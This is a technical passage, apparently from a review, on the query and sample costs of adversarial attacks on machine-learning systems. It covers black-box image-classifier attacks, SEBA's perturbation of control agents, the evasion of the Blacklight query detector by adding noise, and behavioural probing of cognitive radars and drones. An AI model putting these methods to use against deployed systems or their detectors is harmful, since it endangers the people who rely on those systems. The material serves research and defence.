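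The second row shows that the number of interactions depends on the share of candidates that work. *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) shows more generally that if m out of n options are better than the rest by ε, finding one of them takes on the order of (n/m)/ε² trials. Many earlier results required a number of trials proportional to n because the searcher had to prove that its choice was close to the best available, and an untested option might always be better. An adversary doesn't need this proof, only a tactic that works.

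Knowing how the candidates are related can help even more. Suppose a drone detects a decoy at every distance up to some limit and at none beyond it, and the adversary wants to find that limit among 1,000 possible distances. If the results are reliable, the adversary can find it in ten tests by testing the middle of the remaining range each time. Without knowing that there is a single limit, the adversary would have to test all 1,000 distances to be sure where the drone detects the decoy.

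Uesato and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge reduces the number of episodes needed to find a failure. During training, they recorded the starting conditions under which earlier, weaker versions of the humanoid fell. They trained a network on these records to predict which conditions were dangerous, then tested the finished humanoid on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. This reduced the typical number of episodes needed from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid, and from 1,000 to 5 for a simulated racing car.

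These savings depend on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways related to how the final version fails. The testers also had the agent's training records and could choose its starting conditions. An adversary would have to steal such records or produce something similar.

### Comparing tactics

An adversary with several tactics that sometimes work may want to know which is best. Each tactic's measured success rate varies by chance, and halving the typical error takes four times as many trials. Telling apart two success rates that differ by Δ therefore takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials.

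If two tactics work 50 and 30 percent of the time, an adversary who tries each one 46 times has about a 2 percent chance of ranking them wrongly, because the true difference is twice the typical error in the measured difference. If the rates are 50 and 40 percent, the same confidence takes 196 trials of each.

Statisticians have studied the version with many options since the 1950s. It is now called best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, review results in which the number of trials scales with the sum of 1/Δ² over all the options. For each inferior option, Δ is the difference between its success rate and that of the best option. For the best option, Δ is the difference between its success rate and the runner-up's. With one tactic at 50 percent and nine at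 30 percent, every Δ is 0.2 and the sum is 250. If one of the nine works 45 percent of the time instead, the sum rises to 1,000. Most of those trials would go into distinguishing two almost equally good tactics, so an adversary that would accept either can skip them.

An adversary can also save trials by dropping poor tactics early and by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a classic result for two options with normally distributed outcomes, where the experimenter knows both averages but not which option has which. In that case, stopping early takes on average about a quarter of the trials that a fixed-size test needs. They also show that this advantage disappears when the averages are unknown, as they usually are for someone testing an unfamiliar machine.

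### Unreliable reports of success

So far the adversary has always known whether an attempt worked. Suppose instead that each report is wrong with probability η, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. A tactic with true success rate p then appears to succeed at the rate

p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = η + (1 − 2η)p

Errors in the reports shrink every difference Δ between tactics by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the fraction of reports that are wrong. The number of trials needed is proportional to 1/Δ², so it grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². The adversary needs about 1.6 times as many trials if one report in ten is wrong, four times as many if one in four is wrong, and 25 times as many if four in ten are wrong. If half are wrong, the reports carry no information, and no number of trials is enough.

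*Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) contains the same factor in its upper bound on the number of samples a reinforcement learning algorithm needs. The paper's method corrects the reports so that they are right on average. If a success is worth 1, a failure is worth 0, and a quarter of reports are wrong, the learner counts each reported success as 1.5 and each reported failure as −0.5. A real success then averages 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1. But the corrected values vary more than the true ones, so learning takes longer.

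Reporting errors matter more when real successes are rare. With perfect reports, about ten trials each are enough to tell a tactic that works 30 percent of the time from one that never works, by the same standard of twice the typical error. If a quarter of the reports are wrong, the two tactics appear to work 40 and 25 percent of the time, and telling them apart takes 76 trials each. Waiting for a first success also stops working as a rule, because a useless tactic will probably be reported as successful within three attempts.

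Independent errors at a known rate are a mild case of unreliable reports. The victim's owner may hide or fake damage, and the adversary may misjudge its own error rate. Wang, Liu and Li cite an earlier proof that every learner can be misled if nothing is assumed about how the reports go wrong.

### Learning a full response

Each tactic above was a single choice. Many exploits require a sequence of actions that depends on what the victim does, as when the Go adversary slowly encircles a ring of the victim's stones. In the most general case, the adversary has to learn what to do in every situation.

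Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, worked out how many samples this takes in the worst case. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number is

N / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

N is the number of state-action pairs, each consisting of a situation and an action available in it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives a reward t steps ahead γ^t times the weight of one now, so the learner looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. ε is the largest acceptable error in the learner's estimate of the total future reward from any pair. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

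With N = 1,000, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, the learner looks about ten steps ahead, the total reward is at most 10, and the error can be at most 5 percent of that maximum. The formula gives 1,000 / (0.001 × 0.25), or four million samples. If each engagement lasted 100 steps and each step supplied one useful sample, that would take 40,000 engagements. Raising γ to 0.99, so that the learner looks about 100 steps ahead, multiplies the number of samples by 1,000 if ε stays the same.

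A simple method achieves this bound. It tries every pair equally often, here 4,000 times, and records which situation follows. It then calculates the best actions as if the recorded frequencies were the true probabilities. Azar and colleagues prove that no method can do much better on the hardest problems. With the large constants they give, a 95 percent guarantee in this example would take about 3.4 billion samples, so the figure of four million is useful mainly for seeing how the number of samples needed grows. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) reviews later work that extends bounds of this kind from estimating rewards to finding a nearly optimal policy.

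The bound can greatly overstate how many interactions an adversary needs. Go has about 10^170 decision points, yet the cyclic adversary needed only about 136 million moves, because its neural network applied what it learned in one position to similar ones. The bound covers the hardest possible problem with N pairs, in which learning about one pair gives no information about another. It also requires accurate estimates for every pair, whereas an exploit only has to work in the situations it leads to.

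An adversary can also limit itself to a small set of strategies. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound of order C/ε² for this case, where C depends on the set of strategies and can be small even when the number of situations is huge. An adversary with ten scripted manoeuvres can test each about 1/ε² times. Measuring their success rates to within about 0.1 (ε = 0.1) takes roughly 1,000 engagements in total, however complicated the world is.

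The bound is too optimistic in other respects. It assumes the learner can choose any situation and action and see what follows. For an adversary, this requires gray-box access to the victim and a simulator for everything else. An adversary that can only play against the victim will need more steps.

The bound also assumes that the learner sees the whole situation. When part of it is hidden, two situations that look the same may call for different actions, and the combination lock is a severe example. Ma and colleagues deal with a milder case, where the adversary's agents can't always see every member of the victim's team. Their method learns a separate policy for each number of visible victims, so a team of three requires four policies. Each policy gets only part of the data, and those for rare cases might get too little to learn from, so the method shares records between similar cases.

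### Ways to reduce the need

An adversary can also replace real trials with simulated ones. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a parking agent's step-by-step training records to predict the agent's actions and their results. They used the model to search for dangerous parking layouts and tried only the 50 most promising on the real agent. On average, 14.5 of these caused failures that did not appear in the records, compared with 0.5 of 50 random layouts. The success rate per trial rose from 1 to 29 percent. If trials were independent, that would cut the number needed for a 95 percent chance of at least one such failure from about 300 to 9.

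In the same experiment, Xu and colleagues retried the recorded parking failures on the finished agent, and more than half no longer occurred. Data on an earlier version of a victim can guide a search, but the adversary still has to test the results on the current version.

An adversary needs fewer trials when feedback is more detailed, because a yes-or-no result carries little information when the answer is nearly always no. In the search among 1,000 tactics, each random attempt yields at most about 0.004 bits, while identifying the right tactic takes about 10 bits. If the 1,000 tactics are combinations of three choices with ten options each, and the right combination always works, an adversary that sees only the final result may have to try all 1,000, but 30 trials are enough if it can see after each choice whether that choice was right. An adversary that can watch a drone hesitate or change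 course may therefore learn much more from each encounter than one that learns only whether the attack failed.

An adversary can pool its trials across identical copies of a victim. If 500 drones run the same policy, 10,000 attempts come to 20 per drone, and what works against one should work against the others in the same circumstances. Ma and colleagues note that an exploit against one manufacturer's system exposes everyone who uses it. Pooling works less well if many attempts happen at once, because the results of one can't guide the others. The people making the attempts also have to share their results before an update changes the victim.

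Owners can reduce this advantage by giving different copies different policies. The adversary then can't tell which policy it faces, and in this case, which Liu and colleagues analysed, the number of interactions it needs can grow exponentially with the length of an engagement. In practice the protection may be much weaker. When Ma and colleagues tested victims that used several policies, the attacks became only moderately less effective.

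## Black-box attacks designed to use few queries

The attacks on Go programs queried the victim's network billions of times because their designers were trying to save computing time. Researchers who attack image classifiers have tried harder to save queries, since many companies run their classifiers on their own servers and charge for each image. In the easiest case, these researchers have cut the number of queries from millions to a few dozen. Attacks on agents that act over time use the same techniques but still take hundreds of thousands of queries.

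An image classifier scores each possible class, such as "dog" or "truck", and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is an image that the adversary has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers cap the size of the alteration. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a cap of 0.05 lets each value change by at most 5 percent of the range. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a wrong label the adversary chose beforehand.

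An adversary with access to the classifier's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the classifier's error. It can then change all the pixels at once. A black-box adversary has to use the classifier's outputs to work out which way to change each pixel.

### Attacks that read the scores

The obvious method is to change one pixel value at a time and see how the scores move. A typical test image has about 150,000 values, so trying each one in both directions takes 300,000 queries, and that pays for only one step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once in random patterns instead. For each random pattern u, the adversary queries the classifier on x + σu and on x − σu, where x is the current image and σ is a small number. After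 n patterns it estimates the gradient as

g = 1/(2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σu) − P(x − σu)] · u

where P is the score of the class the adversary wants and the sum runs over the patterns. If adding a pattern gives a score of 0.12 and subtracting it gives 0.08, the pattern enters the sum with a weight of 0.04. A pattern with the opposite effect gets −0.04. The adversary moves the image a small step in the direction of the estimate, trims any pixel that exceeds the cap, and repeats. If each estimate used 50 queries, 10,000 queries would pay for 200 steps.

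Ilyas and colleagues used this method to make an image classifier give a wrong label they had chosen, and succeeded in 99 percent of trials. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The median attack took 11,550 queries, while earlier methods needed on the order of millions.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, which needs no gradient. The adversary covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then picks a square at a random position, shifts the colours inside it as far as the cap allows, and makes one query. It keeps the change if the gap between the scores of the correct class and the next-highest class has narrowed, and discards it otherwise. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, and the search ends when another class scores higher than the correct one. On ImageNet, the attack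 took on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier attack of its kind. It also works against classifiers whose defences hide or distort the gradient.

Attacks that can change only a small part of the image are harder. *STROKE* (2026), which covers about 1 or 2 percent of the image with thin marks, needs up to a few thousand queries to reach high success rates.

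### Attacks that see only the label

If the classifier returns only a label, most small changes to an image have no visible effect, so the adversary can't tell whether it is getting closer. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to the altered image many times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label. This count serves as a substitute score, but each count takes many queries, and the median targeted attack took 2.7 million.

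Other label-only attacks start from an image that the classifier already mislabels and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong, which means following the boundary between the two labels. In HopSkipJump, a widely used attack of this type, the adversary repeats three stages. It first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one. It then queries random points nearby and uses their labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. Finally, it jumps in that direction. The second stage uses most of the queries.

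An adversary can use fewer queries by changing every pixel value by the same amount r and searching only for which values to raise and which to lower. Each pattern of increases and decreases has a smallest r at which the label changes, and the attack succeeds once that r is below the cap. In RayS, an early version, the adversary starts by raising every value. It then reverses the direction of half the image, then quarters, then eighths, keeping each reversal that reduces r. Later versions first test each reversal at the current r. If the label is still correct, the reversal hasn't helped, and the adversary can discard it after one query.

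*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DPAttack, which improves the starting pattern by deriving it from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the original photograph. This requires no queries. On one common classifier, the starting pattern changed the label at a typical r of 0.07, close to the cap of 0.05, compared with 0.53 for RayS's starting pattern. DPAttack fooled the classifier on 55 percent of images within 50 queries and on all 200 images within 3,000. The median was 39 queries and the mean was 180, because a few images needed far more than the rest. Against four commercial image-labelling services, it succeeded on 75 to 100 percent of images with about 20 queries each.

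These results are for ordinary classifiers and the easier, untargeted goal. Against a classifier trained on adversarial examples, DPAttack succeeded on about half of the ImageNet images within 1,000 queries. Against a program that locates objects in a scene, which is closer to what a drone's software does, DPAttack succeeded on about 40 percent of images within 50 queries.

Forcing a chosen label still takes many queries. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, found that the main difficulty is reaching the chosen class at all. On ImageNet, a pattern derived from a random image of another class reached it 0.5 percent of the time, and a pattern derived from an image of the chosen class reached it 10 percent of the time. Their attack therefore starts from images of the chosen class, varies them by cropping, rotating and recolouring, and uses one query on each resulting pattern. Within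 5,000 queries, it succeeded in 40 percent of trials with one such image and in 77 percent with 30. In a separate test on small images, it succeeded in about 6 percent of trials against classifiers trained on adversarial examples.

| Source | What the adversary sees | Goal | Cap | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | All scores | Chosen label | 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99% |
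| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 0.05 | 49,624 (median) | 94% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Top label | Chosen label | 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2026 | Top label | Chosen label | 0.2 | 5,000 (limit) | 40–77% |
| RayS, as tested by Liu and colleagues | Top label | Any wrong label | 0.05 | 263 (median) | 100% |
| DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Top label | Any wrong label | 0.05 | 39 (median) | 100% |

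The 2018 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows only roughly how much the methods have improved, because the rows also differ in the classifier and the cap of 0.2 permits a much more visible change. Like the compute figures for Go, these counts are upper limits that better methods keep lowering. For example, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) reports fewer queries than 13 earlier label-only attacks.

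### Attacking an agent that acts over time

Each of these counts is for a single image. An agent that steers by camera sees a new image at every step, so the adversary has to find a new alteration each time. *SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) measured 202 queries per step for Square Attack and 400 for SimBA, which tries adding and subtracting small changes along one direction at a time. Over 1,000 steps, that is 202,000 and 400,000 queries. The adversary would also have to finish each step's queries before the agent's next control decision. If the agent made 20 decisions a second, SimBA would need 8,000 queries a second.

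The alternative is to train a network beforehand that turns any image into a harmful one. SEBA does this for agents that control simulated bodies, such as a running cheetah or a walking figure, from images of 84 by 84 pixels. It lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255, about 3 percent of the range. The adversary trains four networks:

- A generator takes the image that the victim is about to see and produces the alteration.
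- A critic estimates how much reward the victim will collect from then on, given the altered image and the action the victim chose.
- A discriminator tries to tell altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards changes that are hard to see.
- A world model predicts the next image and reward from the preceding images and actions.

The adversary first records real steps of the task and trains the world model on them. It then alternates between two stages. In the first, the generator stays fixed while the victim acts on altered images, and the critic learns from the resulting rewards. In the second, the critic stays fixed while the generator learns to produce images for which the critic predicts low reward. Because the adversary owns the critic, it can calculate the critic's gradient exactly and doesn't need the victim's gradient.

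The world model reduces the amount of real interaction needed in the first stage. After each real step, the adversary simulates four more with the world model and trains on those too. Training took 160,000 real environment steps and 800,000 queries to the victim. Once trained, the generator needs only the current image as input, so it requires no further queries.

| | No attack | SEBA | SimBA | Square Attack | OPTIMAL |
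|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, Cheetah Run | 859 | 2 | 52 | 183 | 272 |
| Reward, Walker Walk | 944 | 36 | 69 | 752 | 631 |
| Reward, Walker Run | 718 | 17 | 33 | 258 | 326 |
| Reward, Reacher Hard | 871 | 0.3 | 3 | 871 | 593 |
| Reward, Hopper Stand | 850 | 1 | 5 | 652 | 332 |
| Environment steps in training | – | 160,000 | none | none | 4 million |
| Victim queries in training | – | 800,000 | none | none | 4 million |
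| Victim queries per step of the attack | – | 0 | 400 | 202 | 0 |

OPTIMAL, an earlier attack, also trains a network beforehand. PA-AD, another earlier attack, needs the same four million steps and queries, as well as the victim's weights. Both use reinforcement learning to choose the alteration, so they have to explore about 21,000 pixel values by trial and error, whereas SEBA's critic supplies a direction for every pixel at once.

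SEBA's advantage over SimBA depends on how long the attack lasts. SimBA reaches 800,000 queries after 2,000 steps, so an adversary disrupting only one engagement of 1,000 steps would make fewer queries with SimBA. SEBA has the advantage if the adversary uses its generator repeatedly.

A variant of SEBA steers the victim rather than just disrupting it. The adversary picks one of the victim's controls and a narrow range of values, then trains the generator to push the control into that range. This worked on 91 to 99 percent of steps, depending on the task. On three Atari games, SEBA trained with 80,000 environment steps and 400,000 queries, while the earlier attacks used two million of each. PA-AD did more damage than SEBA on those games, however.

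### What the world model saves

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of SEBA to see what each contributed. Without the world model, the attack was about as strong but needed 800,000 environment steps instead of 160,000. The number of victim queries was 800,000 either way. With the world model, the victim also has to choose an action in every imagined step, and 160,000 real steps with four imagined steps each would make 800,000 actions.

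In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the world model reduces the number of dynamics samples but not the number of opponent samples. This helps a lot when the environment is slow or expensive to run and the adversary has access to the victim's network. Without that access, the adversary would have to actually run all 800,000 steps or train a stand-in for the victim.

When the critic trained on clean images instead of altered ones, the attack became much weaker, and the victim's reward on Walker Walk rose from 36 to 118. The critic needs data on how the victim behaves under attack, so an adversary would probably find recordings of the victim operating undisturbed a poor substitute.

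Some agents may also resist this kind of attack better than the agents SEBA attacked. In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, an agent whose running memory of what it has seen dilutes alterations to single images. Even with access to the weights and a cap three times as large as SEBA's, their attack lowered the reward on Walker Walk by only 26 percent, while SEBA lowered it by 96 percent on a different agent.

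### SEBA's assumptions and a fielded system

SEBA is a black-box attack because the adversary never sees the weights. Like the attack that Fan and colleagues tested, it still requires the adversary to replace the victim's sensor input at every step, and it requires this during training too. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* calls such tampering impractical in many real applications. The adversary in that paper does not alter the input, but it can still see everything the victim observes. Changing the sensor input from outside the system, with paint or light, is a separate problem.

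During training the adversary also reads the victim's exact action at every step. Someone watching a drone can see it bank but can't see the command sent to its motors, and wind or a delay in the controls can make that command harder to infer. A simulator also provides a reward at each step, based on how far the cheetah ran. An enemy drone provides no such measure of its mission's progress, so the adversary would need its own score, such as the drone's distance from its target, which it may be able to measure only some of the time.

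In a simulator, 800,000 queries is a modest number because a neural network can answer in milliseconds, never wears out, and can restart the task on command. At 8 milliseconds per answer, the queries take less than two hours. The earlier attacks would need almost nine hours at the same rate, so the label "sample-efficient" is fair.

In the field, each such query means showing a working machine a particular altered scene and recording its next control decision. A drone that makes 20 decisions a second would need about 11 hours of flight to make 800,000, and the adversary would have to control its camera image and record every decision throughout. At 30 seconds per encounter, that would take more than 1,300 encounters.

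The attacks on single images look more feasible, since 39 queries would fit into two seconds of video. But those queries are small variations on one image, whereas the view from a moving drone changes constantly. The adversary would also need to read the drone's label for each frame. If the adversary could learn the label only from whether the drone attacked, each query would take a separate pass, so 39 queries would take 39 passes over nearly the same scene.

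### Limiting and detecting queries

The owner of an online classifier can make queries expensive. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial service that gave users 2,500 free images and then charged $2.40 per thousand. At that price, their label-only attack would have cost about $6,500 per image and the attack with full scores about $22. DPAttack's median of 39 queries would fall within the free allowance.

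An owner can also withhold the scores, which in 2018 multiplied the number of queries an attack needed by more than 200. This protects much less against the newest attacks that see only labels. For untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers, DPAttack needs about as few queries as score-based attacks, although *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) still describes label-only attacks as needing thousands of queries and score-based attacks as needing dozens. For services that have to return scores, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) propose defences against score-based attacks.

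A third option is to detect attacks in progress. These attacks send many nearly identical images, which ordinary customers seldom do. Early detectors kept a separate record for each account, so an adversary could evade them by opening several accounts. Blacklight, a later detector, computes a short fingerprint of every image, regardless of who sent it, and raises an alarm when too many fingerprints match. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Blacklight detected five of six earlier attacks every time and the sixth 95 percent of the time, after an average of 11 queries or fewer. It also detected DPAttack in more than three-quarters of trials. But when the researchers added random noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight never detected it, and the attack succeeded on about 40 percent of images within 100 queries.

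### When both sides adapt

A detector's owner can respond to an attack, so one success against a fixed detector doesn't show which side has the advantage. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) models the contest as an "Adversarial Markov Game" and uses reinforcement learning to train both sides.

The detector compares each new image with the last one it flagged as hostile. If the two are similar enough, it returns the classifier's second choice. A refusal would reveal that the query had been detected, and OARS, an earlier adaptive attack, relies on that signal. A false answer gives no such warning and distorts the adversary's estimate of the classifier's decision boundary. When both sides adapt, the defender learns how similar two images must be before it returns a false answer, while the adversary learns attack settings such as how far from the boundary to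 probe and how many probes to make. Against the stronger defences, the adversary also learned when to disguise its queries by rotating or shifting the image slightly.

The table gives success rates within 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Guessing Smart is a label-only attack in which every query is a possible adversarial example.

| Adversary | Defender | HopSkipJump | Guessing Smart |
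|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 100% | 5% |
| Adaptive | None | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 7% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Fixed | 85% | 93% |
| Fixed | Adaptive | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive | Trained, then frozen | 2% | 30% |
| Adaptive | Adaptive | 1–23% | 0–5% |

A fixed detector reduced HopSkipJump's success from 100 to 7 percent, but an adversary that adapted to the detector raised it to 85 percent. A defender that adapted in turn reversed most of that gain. When both learned at once, the outcome varied between runs, and the table gives the best run for each side. The defender had the advantage on these photographs, but on a set of handwritten digits, adaptive adversaries still won up to 39 percent of the time against trained defenders. Blacklight, which doesn't adapt, did worse on the photographs, losing to the adaptive adversary in 78 percent of trials with HopSkipJump and 98 percent with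 Guessing Smart.

The limit of 5,000 queries covers only the final test on each image. The adversary had already practised on many other images against the same defender, and those queries don't appear in the table. An adversary with a few dozen encounters could not tune its attack this way. It would be closer to the fixed adversary, which rarely succeeded against any detector.

These detectors would be hard for owners of fielded machines to copy, however. A drone's camera constantly produces nearly identical images, so a detector that looks for repetition would keep raising false alarms. False answers are also riskier for a machine that has to act on them. On CIFAR-10 they lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than half a percentage point, but a drone that wrongly suspected an attack would act on its second-best reading of the scene. If the adversary spread its attempts over a fleet,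 each drone would see only a few of them, so the owner would have to collect and compare the drones' recordings to notice a pattern.

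## Inferring a decision rule by watching and provoking reactions

An adversary in the field can seldom feed inputs to a machine directly, but it can act in front of the machine and record the machine's reactions. In behavioural probing, the adversary chooses its actions so that these reactions reveal the machine's decision rule. Military research has applied this method to radars that adapt to the targets they track and to swarms of attacking drones.

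### Radars that adapt to their target

A cognitive radar changes its settings, such as the shape of its pulses or the time it spends on each target, based on what it has learned about the target. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2020), Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues worked out what a target could learn from these changes.

In each probe, the target, for example a drone, flies for a while with a certain pattern of unpredictable manoeuvres. A list of numbers, α, describes the pattern, with one number for each component of the motion. A larger number means less predictable motion in that component. The radar's response is another list, β, which gives how precisely it measures each component. The radar can't measure everything precisely, so the model requires α·β ≤ 1, where α·β is the sum of the products α(1)β(1), α(2)β(2) and so on. In economic terms, α is a list of prices and β is what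 a shopper buys with a budget of 1.

The radar counts as cognitive if it always picks the β that maximises some utility U(β) within this budget. The utility is a score for each combination of precisions, and it rises whenever any one precision rises. The adversary doesn't know U and has to infer it from the radar's choices.

A radar is convenient to probe because it responds by transmitting a signal towards the target, where a receiver can pick it up. But each probe requires the target to keep up a pattern of manoeuvres for many radar measurements, because the model describes the radar's tracking after it has settled.

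### Afriat's test

The economist Sydney Afriat published a test in 1967 that shows whether a shopper's purchases fit the maximisation of any utility at all. Applied to N probes and responses, it looks for two numbers per probe, φ and λ, with every λ above zero, such that for every pair of probes k and s

φ_s − φ_k − λ_k α_k·(β_s − β_k) ≤ 0

Here φ_k is the utility of response k, and λ_k is how fast utility would have risen with a larger budget. Some utility function explains all the responses if and only if such numbers exist. Krishnamurthy (2025) gives a proof in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* and notes that linear programming can find the numbers. With 50 probes, there are 2,500 inequalities in 100 unknowns, which is a small problem for a computer.

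Suppose the adversary uses two probes, (1, 2) and (2, 1). Under the first, a unit of precision in the second component uses twice as much of the budget as a unit in the first. Under the second, the reverse is true. The table shows two possible pairs of responses. Each response uses the whole budget of 1.

| Responses to (1, 2) and (2, 1) | Cost of the second response under the first probe | Cost of the first response under the second probe | Result |
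|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Fails |

In the first row, the radar puts its whole budget on the component with the lower weight in the probe. Each response would exceed the budget under the other probe, so the two choices don't conflict. The inequalities reduce to φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ λ₂, and setting both φ to 0 and both λ to 1 satisfies them.

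In the second row, the radar each time chooses the component that uses more of its budget per unit. Under the first probe, its other response would have used only half the budget and left the rest for extra precision, so the response it chose must have the higher utility. Under the second probe, the same argument gives the opposite ranking. The inequalities become φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −0.5λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −0.5λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.5(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λ are positive.

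Two probes are a weak test, because a radar that split its budget at random, with every split equally likely, would pass eight times out of nine. If the adversary used each probe ten times, the random radar would pass only about 3 percent of the time. So about 20 probes are enough to distinguish a radar that optimises from one that responds at random, provided the adversary can measure the responses exactly.

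### What a few probes leave open

Learning which utility the radar maximises is harder than learning that it maximises some utility. If the utility has the form wβ(1) + β(2), where w is the weight of the first component relative to the second, the responses in the first row of the table fit any w between 0.5 and 2. They also fit utilities of other forms, such as the sum of the squares of the two precisions.

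An adversary needs to predict the radar's next response. Krishnamurthy's method keeps every response that can be added to the data without failing Afriat's test. After the two responses in the first row, a new probe of (1, 3) allows only one response, (1, 0), because the radar already chose (1, 0) when each unit of the second component used less of the budget. But for a probe of (1, 1), every possible split of the budget passes, so the data don't narrow the prediction. The adversary can predict the radar's response to probes more extreme than those it has tried, but may know nothing about its response to those in between.

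The adversary needs far fewer probes if it knows that the utility has the form wβ(1) + β(2), because a probe of (t, 1) then shows whether w is above or below t. Each probe can halve the remaining range, so ten more would narrow it from 1.5 to about 0.0015. As with a short list of candidate tactics, most of the saving comes from what the adversary knew beforehand.

The adversary also has to know the budget constraint, at least up to a scale factor. The researchers derive the constraint from the Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, and an adversary would have to guess that the enemy's radar works similarly.

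### Noisy measurements and better probes

A target measures the radar's response imperfectly, so even a radar that always maximises its utility may fail the exact test. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest relaxation of the inequalities that lets the data pass, and compare it with the relaxation that measurement errors alone could require. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly rejects a utility maximiser at most 5 percent of the time.

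They tried this on a simulated radar that divides its time among three targets. The adversary controls all three, and each carries a receiver that estimates the share of time it gets. With 20 rounds of randomly chosen probes and typical errors of 0.1 in each estimated share, the test classified practically every radar as cognitive, including those that divided their time at random. After the researchers optimised the probes, it misclassified the random radars only about 20 percent of the time.

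At each iteration, the optimisation shifted all the probes slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, compared the two error rates, and moved the probes towards the lower one. It ran for 200 iterations, each testing two sets of 20 probes in 100 trials per set, for a total of 800,000 simulated responses. No target could collect that many from a real radar, but an adversary can run the optimisation offline and then fly only the 20 optimised probes, provided its simulated radars resemble the real one closely enough.

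Other facts about a radar take longer to learn. *Adversarial Radar Inference* (Krishnamurthy, 2020) considers a target that tries to infer the radar's estimate of the target's position and the accuracy of the radar's sensor. The target sees only the radar's actions, which depend on an estimate made from noisy measurements. In one version of the problem, two trackers pass estimates back and forth, and the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) after n observations, compared with 1/n in ordinary estimation. Halving the typical error then takes 64 times as many observations, rather than four times as many.

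### How a radar can hide its utility

A radar that suspects probing can mislead the adversary by responding slightly worse than it could. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, show how to calculate such responses. The radar first works out its best responses and the margin by which its true utility satisfies Afriat's inequalities. It then searches for responses that shrink this margin to a fraction 1 − η of its original size while giving up as little utility as possible. Setting η = 0 changes nothing, while at η = 1 the true utility barely satisfies the inequalities and so lies at the edge of the set of utilities that the adversary computes. An adversary that picks a utility from the middle of the set, which is a natural choice, will then pick a wrong one.

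In simulations with 50 probes, the loss of performance grew with η, but Pattanayak and colleagues describe it as small compared with the confusion the masking caused. The loss depended heavily on the radar's utility. A radar that maximised the sum of the squares of its precisions needed changes about ten times smaller than one that maximised the sum of their square roots. When the adversary's measurements are noisy, the most extreme form of masking makes the radar respond the same way to every probe, so it reveals nothing about its utility but gains nothing from being adaptive.

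The linear example shows why the radar can deceive the adversary with little loss of utility. Suppose the true weight w is 1.1 and the adversary sends the probe (1, 1). The best response is (1, 0), with a utility of 1.1. If the radar responds with (0, 1) instead, it gets 1.0, a loss of 9 percent on that response, and the adversary concludes that w is between 0.5 and 1. Probes closer to the true weight would reveal more to the adversary, and the radar loses less utility by answering them wrongly.

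Masking also depends on demanding conditions, however. The calculation assumes that the radar knows all the probes before it chooses its responses, whereas a real radar would have to respond to each one as it arrived. It also assumes that the radar knows which inference method the adversary uses and that the adversary is unaware of the masking. An adversary that suspected deception could give less weight to responses that would have been easy to fake, but the paper leaves this case for later work.

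### Naming a swarm's tactic

The same theory extends to groups. Krishnamurthy describes tests of whether several radars or drones coordinate their choices, and warns that all possible data may pass such a test unless it makes specific assumptions about the game the group is playing. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School avoided this problem by starting from a short list of rules that a swarm might follow.

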